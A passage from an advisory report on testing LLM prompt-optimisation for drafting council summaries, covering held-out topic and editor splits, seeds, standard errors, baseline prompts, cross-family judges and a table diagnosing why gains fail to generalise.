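Ten summaries on two topics could reveal a serious failure but not a small loss. The office can get more from its data by repeating the whole process four times, with different topics in the test set each time, so that every summary is used for testing once. This measures how well the search procedure works on new topics rather than how well any single prompt does, because each round produces a different prompt.

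If several people wrote the summaries, the office should run a separate search that leaves out one editor's work, then test the result on that editor's summaries. Splitting by topic and editor at once would leave too few texts in each set.

For each split, the office should run at least three searches with different random seeds and report the average and range of the test gains. It should choose a prompt using only the validation scores, because choosing by test results would bring back the selection effect that the test set was meant to avoid.

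The council approves new summaries all the time, and these are the best test of future performance if they are kept out of the prompt search. For a few months, editors could write some of them without seeing a machine draft, since people tend to keep much of any draft they start from. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about eight percentage points with 40 new summaries and five with 100.

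Detecting small differences takes many more test examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the typical standard error of the difference between two methods was 2.1 points with about 200 test examples, and increasing the number to between 731 and 1,000 only halved it. The council can therefore hope to detect a large improvement, but not to tell which of two good prompts is better.

If the office changes the prompt because of a test result, the summaries used in that test become validation texts, and the office needs new ones for the next test.

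The office should compare the learned rules with simple alternatives by also running the seed prompt, the editors' own instructions and a prompt with sample summaries on every test report. A new topic may be harder for every prompt, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the learned rules have failed. The office should also count how many summaries improved and how many got worse for each topic.

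**The gains need a second measure.** Editors should compare the drafts blind, and a judge from another model family should score them. Lumer and colleagues used OpenAI judges in the search, then rescored 12 test tasks with a Claude model. The gain was 0.129 with the Claude judge and 0.069 with the OpenAI judges, so the improvement didn't depend on the judge's family, though 12 tasks are too few to compare the two figures.

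Before each switch to a new model, the office should run the old prompt and the seed prompt with that model on a reserved batch of reports. If the old prompt no longer does better than the seed prompt, removing its rules one at a time will show which are now harmful.

The pattern of results can help the office decide what to change.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on validation reports, but not on new reports about the same topics | Luck or overfitting | Use more validation reports and fewer candidates |
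| Gain on familiar topics, but not on new ones | Rules that are too narrow | Generalise those rules or write a separate prompt |
| Gain on one editor's summaries, but not on another's | Personal habits among the rules | Ask the editors which habits belong to the house style |
| Gain according to the judge, but not the editors | A flaw in the score | Change the judge before searching again |
| Gain with the old model, but not with the new one | Rules that correct the old model's habits | Remove those rules or repeat the search |
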